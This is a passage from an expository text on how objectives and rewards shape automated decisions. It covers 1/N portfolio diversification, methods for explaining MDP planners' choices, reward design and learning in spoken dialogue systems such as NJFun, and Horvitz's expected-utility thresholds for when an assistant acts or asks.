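Small errors in those estimates can produce extreme portfolios. Suppose two funds both truly return 8% a year above the safe rate, are equally risky and have a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first fund's return at 9% instead, the optimizer puts 106% of the money into it and bets 6% against the other. This lowers the return per unit of risk by only about 3%. With 50 funds, however, there are 50 returns and 1,275 variances and covariances to estimate, and the errors add up.

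*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 portfolio-optimizing models with 1/N, a rule that divides the money equally among the N available assets. It tested each method on seven datasets, using periods that the method's estimates had not covered. No model was consistently better than 1/N in return per unit of risk, in the guaranteed return an investor would find equally good, or in the amount of trading required. The gain from optimizing was smaller than the loss from estimation error.

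A popular version of the finding is that an investor with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data before optimization beat 1/N. Collins traces this claim in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and finds that the academic evidence is less clear than the popular version suggests. The 500-year figure comes from a simulation with parameters based on the US stock market, and would differ for other markets. An article in Benefits Canada, a magazine for pension managers, replied that 1/N ignores essential investment knowledge and that optimizers do better with better inputs. A later paper, *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, notes that methods for reducing estimation error depend on how much data the investor has.

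The 1/N rule divides money equally and Dawes's formulas weight attributes equally, but both do well because they ignore noisy data. Splitting the money equally also requires no search, so the optimizer's curse doesn't arise. Unlike most designers of planners, investors can judge the results by their return, which everyone agrees how to measure.

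## Explaining a planner's policy by its reward function

People who act on a planner's advice usually have no agreed measure to check it against, so they may want a reason before they follow it. They can read the reward function, but that alone doesn't explain a choice, because the planner chooses each action by adding up rewards over all the futures it could lead to. A rule-based expert system can list the rules it applied, whereas a planner leaves only a long calculation. One planner that advises students on courses has 117.4 million states. Researchers have therefore tried to pick out the few parts of the calculation that justify a choice.

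### Counting visits to rewarded states

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted visit counts described earlier, and write the policy's value as those counts multiplied by the rewards:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) × R(s), summed over all states s.

λ(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s when the agent starts in s₀. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery robot makes 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 discounted visits to the four squares of its safe route. The total discounted reward is −3.44 for the steps and 7.29 for the delivery at the end. These add up to 3.85, the same value that the Bellman equation gives.

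Designers usually attach rewards to a few kinds of event, such as completing a degree requirement. Khan and colleagues group all the states that give the same reward for the same kind of event, so the sum has one term for each reward value, however many states there are. A program then uses templates to turn terms into sentences that give an action, an event and the number of times the action is likely to lead to that event. If the recommended action has the highest or lowest count of all the actions, the program adds this to the sentence, with stronger wording when the count is at least twice the next highest.

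A single sentence may prove nothing, since a poor action can be the best way to reach one particular event. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of terms that proves the recommendation optimal. It assumes the worst about every term outside the set by replacing its reward with the lowest possible reward of that kind:

V_E = Σ λ_i r_i (terms in the set) + Σ λ_j r_min,j (all other terms).

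If V_E is still higher than the value of every other action, the set is sufficient. To find the smallest sufficient set, the program calculates each term's gain, λ(r − r_min), and adds terms, largest gain first, until the set is sufficient.

The table applies this to the delivery robot's short route, without discounting. It counts delivery and breakage once, at the end of the run.

| Event | Expected count | Reward | Lowest reward of this kind | Gain |
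|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment intact | 0.9 | 0 | −5 | 4.5 |
| Equipment broken | 0.1 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Step taken | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With no terms in the set, the short route is worth −6 in the worst case. Adding the delivery term raises this to 4, and adding the intact-equipment term raises it to 8.5, more than the safe route's 6. The user would read that the short route is likely to deliver the parcel about once, at least as often as any other action, and to leave the equipment intact about 0.9 times, no more often than any other action.

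These two sentences are a valid proof for someone who knows that the safe route scores 6. But they leave out the short route's only advantage, that it saves three steps. Each step always subtracts 1 from the score, so mentioning steps adds nothing to the worst case.

### Course advice and handwashing prompts

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a planner that recommends pairs of elective courses. Students had to pass six electives in three terms and cover three subject areas. The reward function had one part for each requirement, and the probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. In one case, the explanation for recommending two computer science courses was that they would lead to six completed courses about 0.86 times on average, and no other action had a higher average.

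The planner's choice took one sentence to explain in 134 of 182 starting states and two sentences in the other 48. Closer decisions tended to take longer to explain. The second-best action was worth 81% of the best on average in the states that needed two sentences, and 46% in those that needed one.

The second test used a planner that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, with explanations meant for their caregivers. Explanations for 382 random states needed between two and six sentences out of a possible 19. One recommended doing nothing for now, partly because this would lead to about 12.71 steps without a prompt. With the planner's discount factor of 0.95, the 100 steps it looks ahead count as only about 20, so 12.71 is nearly two-thirds of the total, but a caregiver might take it to mean about 13 steps in 100. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that users may need discounting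 explained.

For the course planner, 37 computer science students each rated three generated explanations and two written by human advisors. They understood the generated explanation without further information in 59% of 111 cases, believed it was accurate in 76%, and said it gave them extra information that helped them decide in 71%. When asked which was most convincing, 57% chose both kinds of explanation together, 32% the advisor's alone and 11% the program's alone.

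The students initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of these cases. This shows that the explanations can persuade people, but nobody asked the students to predict what the planner would recommend next.

Students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues filled in the same templates for each student's preferred action. For the delivery robot, this would make the explanation worse. The safe route also delivers the parcel once and leaves the equipment intact every time, so it would look at least as good on both counts.

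### The power-plant assistant

In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues explain a planner's advice using the current state instead of the reward. Their assistant trains power-plant operators to bring a steam drum (a tank of water and steam) back to a safe condition by opening and closing valves. When a trainee makes an error, the assistant shows the correct action, a short reason and a diagram of the plant that highlights one relevant variable. In one example, the correct action is to close the feed-water valve, and the relevant variable is power generation, because the plant is not generating any power.

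The program finds the relevant variable by changing one variable at a time and looking up the value of each resulting state:

relevance(X) = highest V − lowest V, over the states that differ from the current one only in X.

If several variables tie, the program picks the one whose changes most often alter the best action. Its choice matched a human expert's in all 10 test cases. But a variable can greatly affect value without affecting the action, as the delivery reward does for the robot, and the program checks for this only when variables tie.

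Explaining an action by a state variable makes sense here because the reward can be too simple to explain much. *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*, by Reyes, Spaan and Sucar, describes a related assistant whose first reward function gave a reward when the drum's pressure and steam flow were in a safe region, and nothing otherwise. Under this function, every action has the same explanation, which is that it leads toward safety.

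Explanations from such a model also repeat the model's mistakes. A sudden drop in electrical load can push water into the drum. The plant's ordinary control system responds to the rising level by closing the feed-water valve, even though the drum needs more water. Reyes and colleagues warn that their planner may not detect a load drop from its sensors. If it misses one, the explanation will justify the wrong action.

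Elizalde and colleagues tested explanations on 10 potential users with varying experience. One group received suggested actions with explanations, and the other received only the actions. Both groups then handled similar situations without the assistant, and the group that had received explanations did significantly better. This is close to a test of prediction, since the trainees had to work out the correct action themselves. But a human expert had written the explanations, so the result does not show that automatically generated ones would work as well.

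### Splitting the value by reward component

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, answer the question that the students asked, which is why one action is better than another. They calculate a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each component c of the reward, such as fuel or crashes, and these add up to the total value of the action. The explanation is a bar chart of the differences between two actions:

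Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

| Component | Short route | Safe route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Steps | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Breakage | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 6 | +2.5 |

When there are many components, the program shows only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the robot, that set is the saving in steps, since 3 is more than 0.5. The program then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the set is necessary, in this case the breakage bar. This gives the true reason for the choice, unlike the two sentences from the previous method. But the chart leaves out how often each event happens. A breakage bar of −0.5 could come from a 10% chance of losing 5 points or a 50% chance of losing 1.

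The components must also describe the policy the agent follows. One earlier algorithm learned each component's value as if the agent would pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, this led an agent next to a treasure to keep walking into a wall, because taking the treasure would have ended the run and the agent's estimate for the gold component assumed that it could still collect gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead choose the action with the highest total and update every component using that action. They prove that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table.

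### Comparing the plan with alternatives

Users may find whole plans easier to compare than bars in a chart. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot that crosses a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and avoid disturbing people. Its cost function is a weighted sum of these attributes. For each attribute, the program solves the planning problem again, requiring that attribute to improve by a set amount. It then shows the user the alternative plan, what would get better and worse, and a statement that the improvement does not justify the losses.

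For the delivery robot, the explanation would be that the safe route is not worth taking because it lowers the expected number of breakages by 0.1 but takes three more steps. A user can infer that one breakage counts for less than 30 steps in the reward function. Similarly, Sukkerd and colleagues' robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions, so each collision must count for more than 12.5 minutes if the routes are otherwise equal.

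The explanation does not include the weights. It also gives intrusiveness as a count of places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive", without the penalty for each level.

Participants in the experiment were given a set of preferences and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best one available for those preferences. Explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence. Judging a plan this way is a different skill from predicting the robot's route, but it is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the robot's weights match their own.

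### Finding which numbers caused the choice

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) object in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* that each earlier method looks at only one part of the planner's model. Their method can examine state variables, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states. A variable counts as a cause if changing it, possibly along with some others, would change the action. In the basic definition, a cause has a responsibility of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other variables that must also change.

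For the delivery robot, the breakage penalty and the step cost are both causes of taking the short route, because changing either one can make the robot take the other route. The delivery reward is not a cause, because the robot earns it on either route. A sensitivity analysis would give the values at which the robot switches routes, such as the penalty of 30, but a list of causes does not include them.

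Nashed and colleagues ran two studies of about 200 people each, using short clips of a simulated self-driving car. In one, people ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. They placed the causal explanations above those from earlier methods that used the same kind of information. They also preferred explanations based on the current state, such as an empty lane, to those based on rewards.

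In the other study, people rated explanations individually, either as passengers or as drivers who could take control. The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations based on future states. Ratings of trust and understanding were strongly correlated (0.68). Neither study tested whether people understood the car correctly, which the researchers left for future work.

### Whether explanations help people predict

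*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people, none of them computer science majors, could predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, and participants predicted which one before seeing what it did. One group saw no explanations. The others saw either reward bars, which split the agent's predicted future score by type, or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affected the agent's estimates, or both.

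At the end of the study, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's method significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The test statistic implies that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. Comparing everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not gives a smaller effect, about 5% of the variation (p = 0.012).

Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next, and people did not get better with practice. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, every group did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. At one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. At another, 77% of all participants were wrong, although most of those who were right had seen the bars.

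At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. One participant with no explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also accounted for 63% of the cases where people ran out of time. The researchers argue that combining all the decisions hides real effects that point in opposite directions. They may be right, but the study found no general benefit for prediction.

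The learned agent's value estimates were inaccurate, so people might be better at predicting an exact planner. But the reward bars gave them more information than the reward function would have, because the program had already added up the future rewards. The study suggests that looking at the type of reward an agent seeks is not sufficient for predicting its next choice, though *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as sufficient for understanding a choice.

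More recent work often measures how well people do on a task rather than how well they predict the planner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) recruited 131 people to work on plans with the help of explanations and paid a bonus based on the highest utility they achieved. People can do well on this task by trying many plans, even if they can't predict what the planner will produce.

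### When explanations expose a faulty reward

All these methods explain why an action scores well on the stated reward. An explanation of Dantzig's first menu could have correctly stated that vinegar contributed the most fullness without removing the error. In *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge that their method cannot justify the reward function or the probabilities. They argue that it helps designers find mistakes by showing which parts of the model the planner relies on.

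Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a simulated lunar lander whose reward included penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing safely, and hints that rewarded things such as low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the explanation consisted mainly of the speed and distance hints. The same was true of most other decisions, and the penalties and bonus that defined the task had hardly any influence.

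With the potential-based hints described earlier, the difference bars would all be zero as long as the potential is zero wherever a run ends. Large bars mean that the hints could change the best action or that the agent's estimates were wrong. The trained agents still landed safely, so the hints had done no obvious harm, but a designer who saw only the successful landings would not have known how much they depended on the hints.

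The charts also revealed an error outside the reward function. Some components that could only be penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced this to the numerical method used to train the neural networks.

Nashed and colleagues found a faulty reward in an invented example. A robot earns rewards at several goals, loses 1 point for an ordinary move and can visit service points for repairs. When a repair costs 1 point, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of the robot's left turn. When a repair instead earns 2 points, only one of them is, because the robot now plans to visit a service point repeatedly and will never reach the other goal.

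With the same faulty reward, the robot repairs itself even when it is as far from breaking down as possible. The explanation based on the current state is that the robot is at a good place for repairs, which sounds sensible. People in the driving study preferred this kind of explanation, so the most popular explanations may be among the least useful for finding a bad reward.

An attribute missing from the reward function is harder to expose because an explanation has no term for it. The students noticed such gaps themselves. In 69% of cases they wanted more information, and many turned out to want a planner that considered their interests, career plans and the difficulty of the courses. Most of those who kept disagreeing with a recommendation did so because the planner left something out. Khan and colleagues suggested that a system could use such disagreements to update its reward function,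 but left that for later work.

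## Tuning the rewards of spoken dialogue systems

Khan and colleagues left open how a planner could learn from users who disagree with it. Researchers on telephone dialogue systems, which answer questions or take bookings by voice, had already begun to use callers' reactions to set rewards. Because the calls were short and plentiful, the researchers could also check whether callers were happier when the reward was higher.

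### A phone call as a decision process

The dialogue manager decides what the system says next. When designers model it as an MDP, the state summarizes the call so far, including the details the caller has given and the speech recognizer's confidence. The actions are things to say, and the transition probabilities describe how callers respond. According to Paek's *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the usual reward is a small penalty for each turn and a large reward for success or penalty for failure when the call ends. One restaurant-finding system scored each call 20 for success or 0 for failure, minus the number of turns.

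An MDP assumes that the system knows its state, but speech recognizers often get words wrong. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the share at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. They recommend a POMDP, in which the system keeps a probability for every combination of what the caller wants, what the caller just said and what has happened so far. There can easily be more than 10 billion combinations, so practical systems approximate, for example by tracking only the most likely ones.

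Suppose a caller is equally likely to want a train to Boston or Austin, and the recognizer picks the right city 70% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that the caller wants Austin is 0.70 after the recognizer outputs "Austin" once, 0.84 after twice, and 0.93 after three times. A caller who keeps repeating the city will therefore usually be understood, though real recognizers may make the same mistake each time.

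After hearing "Austin" once, the system can book the train or ask again. Booking scores 0.7 × 20 = 14, ignoring the turns already taken. Asking exactly once more wastes a turn. If the two answers agree, the system books the city it would have booked anyway, and if they differ, it has to guess, so its chance of being right is still 70%. But asking until it has heard one city two more times than the other scores 14.4 on average, so the best policy is to ask again. If the reward for success is 15 instead of 20, booking immediately scores 10.5 and asking scores 10.2, so the system books. The size of the success reward therefore determines whether the system checks with the caller, even though the reward function has no term for checking.

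### Asking for a date

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) made up a small example in which a system needs a day and a month from the caller. It has 411 states: 366 complete dates, 12 months without a day, 31 days without a month, a start and an end. The system can ask for the day, the month or both at once, or it can end the call. Each interaction, including the goodbye, costs W_i, each misheard value costs W_e, and each missing value costs W_f. Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, compares three strategies:

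- Hang up without asking: W_i + 2W_f
- Ask for the whole date in one question: 2W_i + 2pW_e
- Ask for the day and month separately: 3W_i + 2qW_e

Here p is the chance of mishearing each value after the combined question, and q is the chance after a separate question. Asking separately is better when p − q is more than W_i / (2W_e). The table uses invented values of W_i = 1, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1.

| Cost of an error | Cost of a missing value | Hang up | One question | Two questions | Cheapest |
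|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 3.2 | 3.4 | one question |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 5 | two questions |
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 32 | 13 | hang up |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | hang up |

With the cost of a missing value set at 5, the system asks one question if an error costs less than 2.5 and two questions if it costs between 2.5 and 40. Above 40, it says goodbye to every caller without asking anything, because a call without questions has no errors and only the cost of missing values discourages hanging up. Raising the error cost to make the system more careful therefore works only up to a point.

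The system can also start hanging up when only the noise on the line changes. If an error costs 10, a missing value costs 5, and the chance of an error rises to p = 0.6 for the combined question and q = 0.45 for separate ones, then hanging up costs 11, one question costs 14 and two questions cost 12. Barzilay's condition for hanging up is that q exceeds (W_f − W_i) / W_e, which is 0.4 here. That condition only makes hanging up cheaper than asking separately. Hanging up is cheaper than the combined question when p exceeds (2W_f − W_i) / 2W_e, or 0.45. If q is 0.42 and p is 0.44, Barzilay's condition holds, but one question is still cheapest, at 10.8.

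A small mistake in describing the function can reverse its meaning. *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, a draft textbook chapter, retells the example but defines the last term as the number of values the system has filled in, instead of the number missing. Under that definition the system is penalized for every value it obtains, so the best policy is always to hang up.

A reader could predict the hang-ups by doing this algebra, but probably not from the names of the three costs alone, since all three sound like reasons to serve the caller well. The designers of a real telephone system avoided the problem by not letting it say goodbye as its first action. Like Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes, this removed the bad option without correcting the objective.

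### NJFun

NJFun, a spoken dialogue system built at AT&T, helped people find things to do in New Jersey, such as visiting a museum or a winery. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) describes how it asked for an activity, a town and a time of day, then searched a database. The designers made the obvious decisions by hand and left two disputed ones to the optimizer, which chose whether to ask an open question (such as "How may I help you?") or a narrower one, and whether to confirm what the speech recognizer had heard. There were two options in each of 42 states, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

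In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version of NJFun that chose randomly between the options. The researchers counted how often each action led to each next state, then found the best policy by value iteration. The reward had no weights that could be set wrongly. It was 1 if the system searched for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. Since this reward came only at the end of a call and had no discount, maximizing it meant maximizing the share of completed tasks.

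Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the optimized system.

| Measure | Range | Random policy | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed exactly (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Task completed, with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the database search | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's overall rating | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
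| "It was easy to find the place that I wanted" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52% of calls to 64%, an increase just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The two related measures also rose, but callers' opinions did not change significantly. Callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings, and the researchers had no firm explanation for this. The reward function predicted which measure would rise, but not whether people would like the system more.

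It also didn't show which callers would benefit. On the last four of each caller's six tasks, when callers were used to the system, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Most of the training calls came from people who already had some practice, so the optimized policy may have suited them better. The same reward could produce a different policy for a service that most people call only once.

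Under the learned policy, NJFun began with an open question and asked narrower ones if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers when the recognizer's confidence was low. When it asked again for the activity, it accepted only an activity, but when it asked again for the town, it generally let the caller give the time as well. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted this complex pattern. Nobody could have predicted it from a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, because it depended on how often the recognizer failed after each kind of question. The designers learned those failure rates from the 311 calls.

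The model also overestimated the learned policy. It gave the policy a value of 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but the policy completed 64% in the test. The optimizer's curse described by Smith and Winkler would produce this kind of overestimate, because the optimizer picked the best of trillions of policies using noisy estimates from a few hundred calls. The change of callers may also explain some of the difference.

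The same bias weakens the comparison with expert-designed policies. Singh and colleagues scored each policy by averaging the rewards of the training calls that happened to follow it. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 calls, but the optimizer had used those calls to choose it. The best standard policy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls, the same as the learned policy's score with new callers. Eleven calls are too few to show that the two policies are equally good, but the result leaves the learned policy's advantage over a good hand-written one uncertain.

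### Fitting the reward to callers' satisfaction

If completing the task does not make callers happier, a designer could try to reward what does. Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman and colleagues proposed a method for this in 1997, called PARADISE. It assumes that callers are satisfied when a system completes their task at a low cost in time and trouble, and it estimates the weights from recorded calls:

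1. The system logs each call, including its length, the number of times the recognizer failed, and whether the caller got the right information.
2. The caller fills in a satisfaction survey.
3. The analyst fits a linear regression that predicts satisfaction from the logged measures.
4. The system uses the fitted formula to score the end of each call, and value iteration or a similar method finds the best policy for those scores.

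The formula is

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ w_i × N(c_i),

where κ measures task success, corrected for how often the system would succeed by chance, and each c_i is a cost such as the number of turns. N subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that the weights do not depend on the units. Suppose α is 0.5 and the weight on turns is 0.2. A call that is one standard deviation better than average on success and one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

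The weights come from callers, but they still depend on the collection of calls because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Swing weights have a similar problem when an attribute's range changes. If a designer reuses the 0.2 for another system whose calls vary twice as much in length, each extra turn counts half as much.

A regression also shows what tends to accompany satisfaction, which may not cause it. Callers usually prefer a system that understands them, so the formula may reward recognition accuracy. An optimizer could then raise accuracy by asking only yes-or-no questions, whose answers are easy to recognize but tedious to give. The recorded calls would contain little evidence about how callers feel after twenty such questions.

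Walker and colleagues used a PARADISE formula as the reward for a system that read email over the phone. According to Singh and colleagues, the system learned choices at only 13 states, so few that designers could conceivably have compared the options by ordinary testing.

### Whether developers can control a reward

Tim Paek of Microsoft Research argued in 2006 that the reward function was perhaps the most hand-crafted part of a method meant to replace hand-crafting. He wrote that a dialogue manager's behavior is very sensitive to its rewards, but that designers nearly always set them by intuition. Designers also usually keep the rewards fixed, although the right ones may depend on the caller. For example, a penalty for each turn suits someone buying an airline ticket but works against someone who wants to compare vacation prices.

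Paek's other objection was that developers cannot easily predict what a change to a learned policy will do. If a customer complains about one odd response several turns into a call, a developer who wrote the rules can find the relevant one and change it. To change one response in a learned policy, the developer may have to alter the rewards, states, transition probabilities or discount factor, and any of these changes can affect other responses. Paek compared this with speech recognition, where commercial developers often preferred hand-written grammars to statistical models because they could predict exactly what a change would do. He thought many developers would be better off writing rules they understood than adjusting a reward.

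NJFun's results suggest that a learned policy is not always so sensitive. Reasonable changes to the discount factor did not alter the policy, and a reward with partial credit for incomplete searches led to very similar choices. In the date example, the error cost can range from 2.5 to 40 without changing the strategy, but a small change that crosses either limit replaces it completely. A developer would therefore need a sensitivity analysis to know how safely a reward can be changed.

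According to Young and colleagues, writing the reward down lets designers state their criteria explicitly, and the total reward gives an objective measure of how well a call went. They also expect optimization to save designers the work of adjusting a policy by hand. Paek accepts that an explicit objective helps in controlled experiments, but he questions how researchers use it. They often test a policy on the same simulated caller that they trained it on, which he calls "essentially cheating", or compare it with hand-written rules that nobody had tuned for the same reward.

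Designers can avoid setting the reward by intuition. Paek suggested learning it by watching people converse and inferring what they were trying to achieve. PARADISE instead fits it to recorded calls. A designer of a new kind of system has no such calls, but can collect some by having a hidden person play the part of the system.

### Learning from live callers

Asking callers whether a call succeeded seems simpler than any of these methods, and it lets the system keep learning after its release. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction with human subjects* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tried this with a system for finding restaurants and pubs in Cambridge, England. Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, made 2,960 calls. A typical task was to find a pub that had a television and allowed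 children, and get its address, phone number and postcode. After each call, the caller pressed 1 if it had succeeded and 0 if not, and the system updated its policy.

The system started by choosing its responses at random. When a caller asked whether a pub allowed children, it gave the pub's phone number, and at the end of the call it tried to confirm a search for a French restaurant. But after 680 calls, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on simulated callers. The researchers then compared callers' ratings with whether the system had given all the information the task required.

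| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that callers rated successful | 36% | 77% | 86% |
| Calls that completed the task | 18% | 54% | 64% |
| Completed calls rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete calls rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers could easily tell that a system had failed when it behaved absurdly, but they rated most failures as successes when it behaved sensibly. Some of this error may come from assigning tasks, since people can forget a detail they never cared about. The measure of completion was also imperfect, because callers sometimes did not ask for everything in the task.

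These errors change the system's incentives. The reward for success is 20, so with the random policy's ratings, the average reward is 16 for a completed call and 5.2 for an incomplete one, a difference of 10.8. With the ratings of the policy trained on simulated callers, the difference is only 5.2, so the system would lose reward by completing the task if finding out the postcode took six more turns. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the extra reward for completing a task shrinks as the system improves.

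Performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls as the system kept learning. This surprised the researchers, and the reward function gave no reason to expect it. Callers' ratings followed task completion for roughly the first 1,500 calls, then diverged from it. More frequent speech recognition errors later in the trial caused some of the fluctuation but did not explain this divergence. Unreliable ratings may also have contributed to the fluctuation, since the system was learning from them.

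In simulations, giving the system a wrong rating 30% of the time did far more damage than speech errors at rates of up to 50%. Gašić and colleagues then trained one policy on all 1,952 recorded calls in the sample and another on only the 1,362 in which the caller's rating matched the task record. The second policy did better, despite having 30% less data. Filtering calls this way requires knowing what the caller wanted, which a public service does not know.

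### Predicting success and rating quality

To handle callers with tasks of their own, Pei-Hao Su and colleagues at Cambridge trained neural networks in 2015 to estimate from the course of a call whether it had succeeded, without being given the task. The training calls came from a simulated caller, so the correct answers were known. When they used the best network's estimates as the reward for live learning, the policy did at least as well as one trained with knowledge of the task.

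"On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems" (2016) describes a system that learned a success predictor and a policy together. It asked a caller for a rating only when the predictor was unsure, which reduced the number of questions, and the predictor allowed for errors in the ratings. The learned predictor replaces a success term that anyone can read, so a reader would know that success adds 20 to the reward but not exactly which calls the system counts as successful.

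Layla El Asri, Romain Laroche and Olivier Pietquin worked on learning the rewards from a set of calls, each with an overall score. They looked for rewards on individual states that would reproduce those scores. The designer no longer has to decide how heavily to penalize a misunderstanding, but the learned rewards still depend on who gave the scores and which calls they heard.

Stefan Ultes and colleagues used interaction quality, a rating that experts give after each exchange in a call, from 1 for very poor to 5 for very good. An expert can notice a string of misunderstandings that a caller would forgive once the bus time finally came through. The researchers trained a model to estimate these ratings and used its estimate at the end of a call in the reward:

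R = 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns.

A rating of 5 is worth 20 points, the same as success in the usual reward, and a rating of 1 is worth nothing. In simulations, policies trained this way completed about as many tasks as those trained on success, had higher estimated satisfaction and coped better with noise. But similar models produced the reward and the satisfaction estimate, so some of the gain in estimated satisfaction was to be expected. The formula still contains a hand-set weight that makes each rating point worth five turns, so a system using it would accept four extra turns to raise its rating from 3 to 4, but not six.

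### Objectives for systems built on language models

Many developers now build customer-service systems by giving a language model written instructions and access to a database. The instructions might be to confirm every cancellation, or never to refund a ticket after departure. A developer can change one response by editing one sentence, which answers part of Paek's objection. However, the model does not search for the policy that best satisfies the instructions, and it may not follow all of them.

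Developers often test these systems with success measures much like NJFun's. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, a second language model plays the customer. A conversation scores 1 if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent gave the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise. τ-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts, with independent errors, has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds tasks in which the customer must also act, such as by changing a phone setting.

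Researchers also use scores of this kind as rewards when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The score has no weights that could be set wrongly, and a program can check it without asking the customer. But it has no penalty per turn, so an agent that asks a customer to confirm the same cancellation four times gets the same reward as one that asks once.

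## Setting the costs of interrupting and asking in assistant programs

τ-bench does not penalize an agent for asking an unnecessary question, but a person at work loses time and attention whenever a program interrupts. Some assistants watch what a person is doing and choose whether to help without asking, ask first or stay silent. Their designers need to decide how bad an unwanted interruption is compared with a missed chance to help.

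### The threshold for acting or asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described how an assistant can use expected utility to choose between acting, asking the user and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. The utilities below are invented.

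| Program's choice | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the option of asking, opening the calendar has an expected utility of p + 0.4(1 − p), and doing nothing has 0.6p + (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.6, so the program should open the calendar above that probability. In general, the threshold is

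p* = C / (C + B),

where B is the benefit of acting when the user wants help (here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4) and C is the cost of acting when the user does not (1 − 0.4 = 0.6). The four utilities affect the choice only through the ratio of C to B, so two designers could write quite different numbers and get the same behavior.

Letting the program ask adds a third option and replaces the single threshold with two. With the utilities in the table, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when p is between 0.4 and 0.8, and open the calendar when p is above 0.8. If the utility of unnecessary questions fell from 0.8 to below 0.55 because they annoyed the user, the program should never ask.

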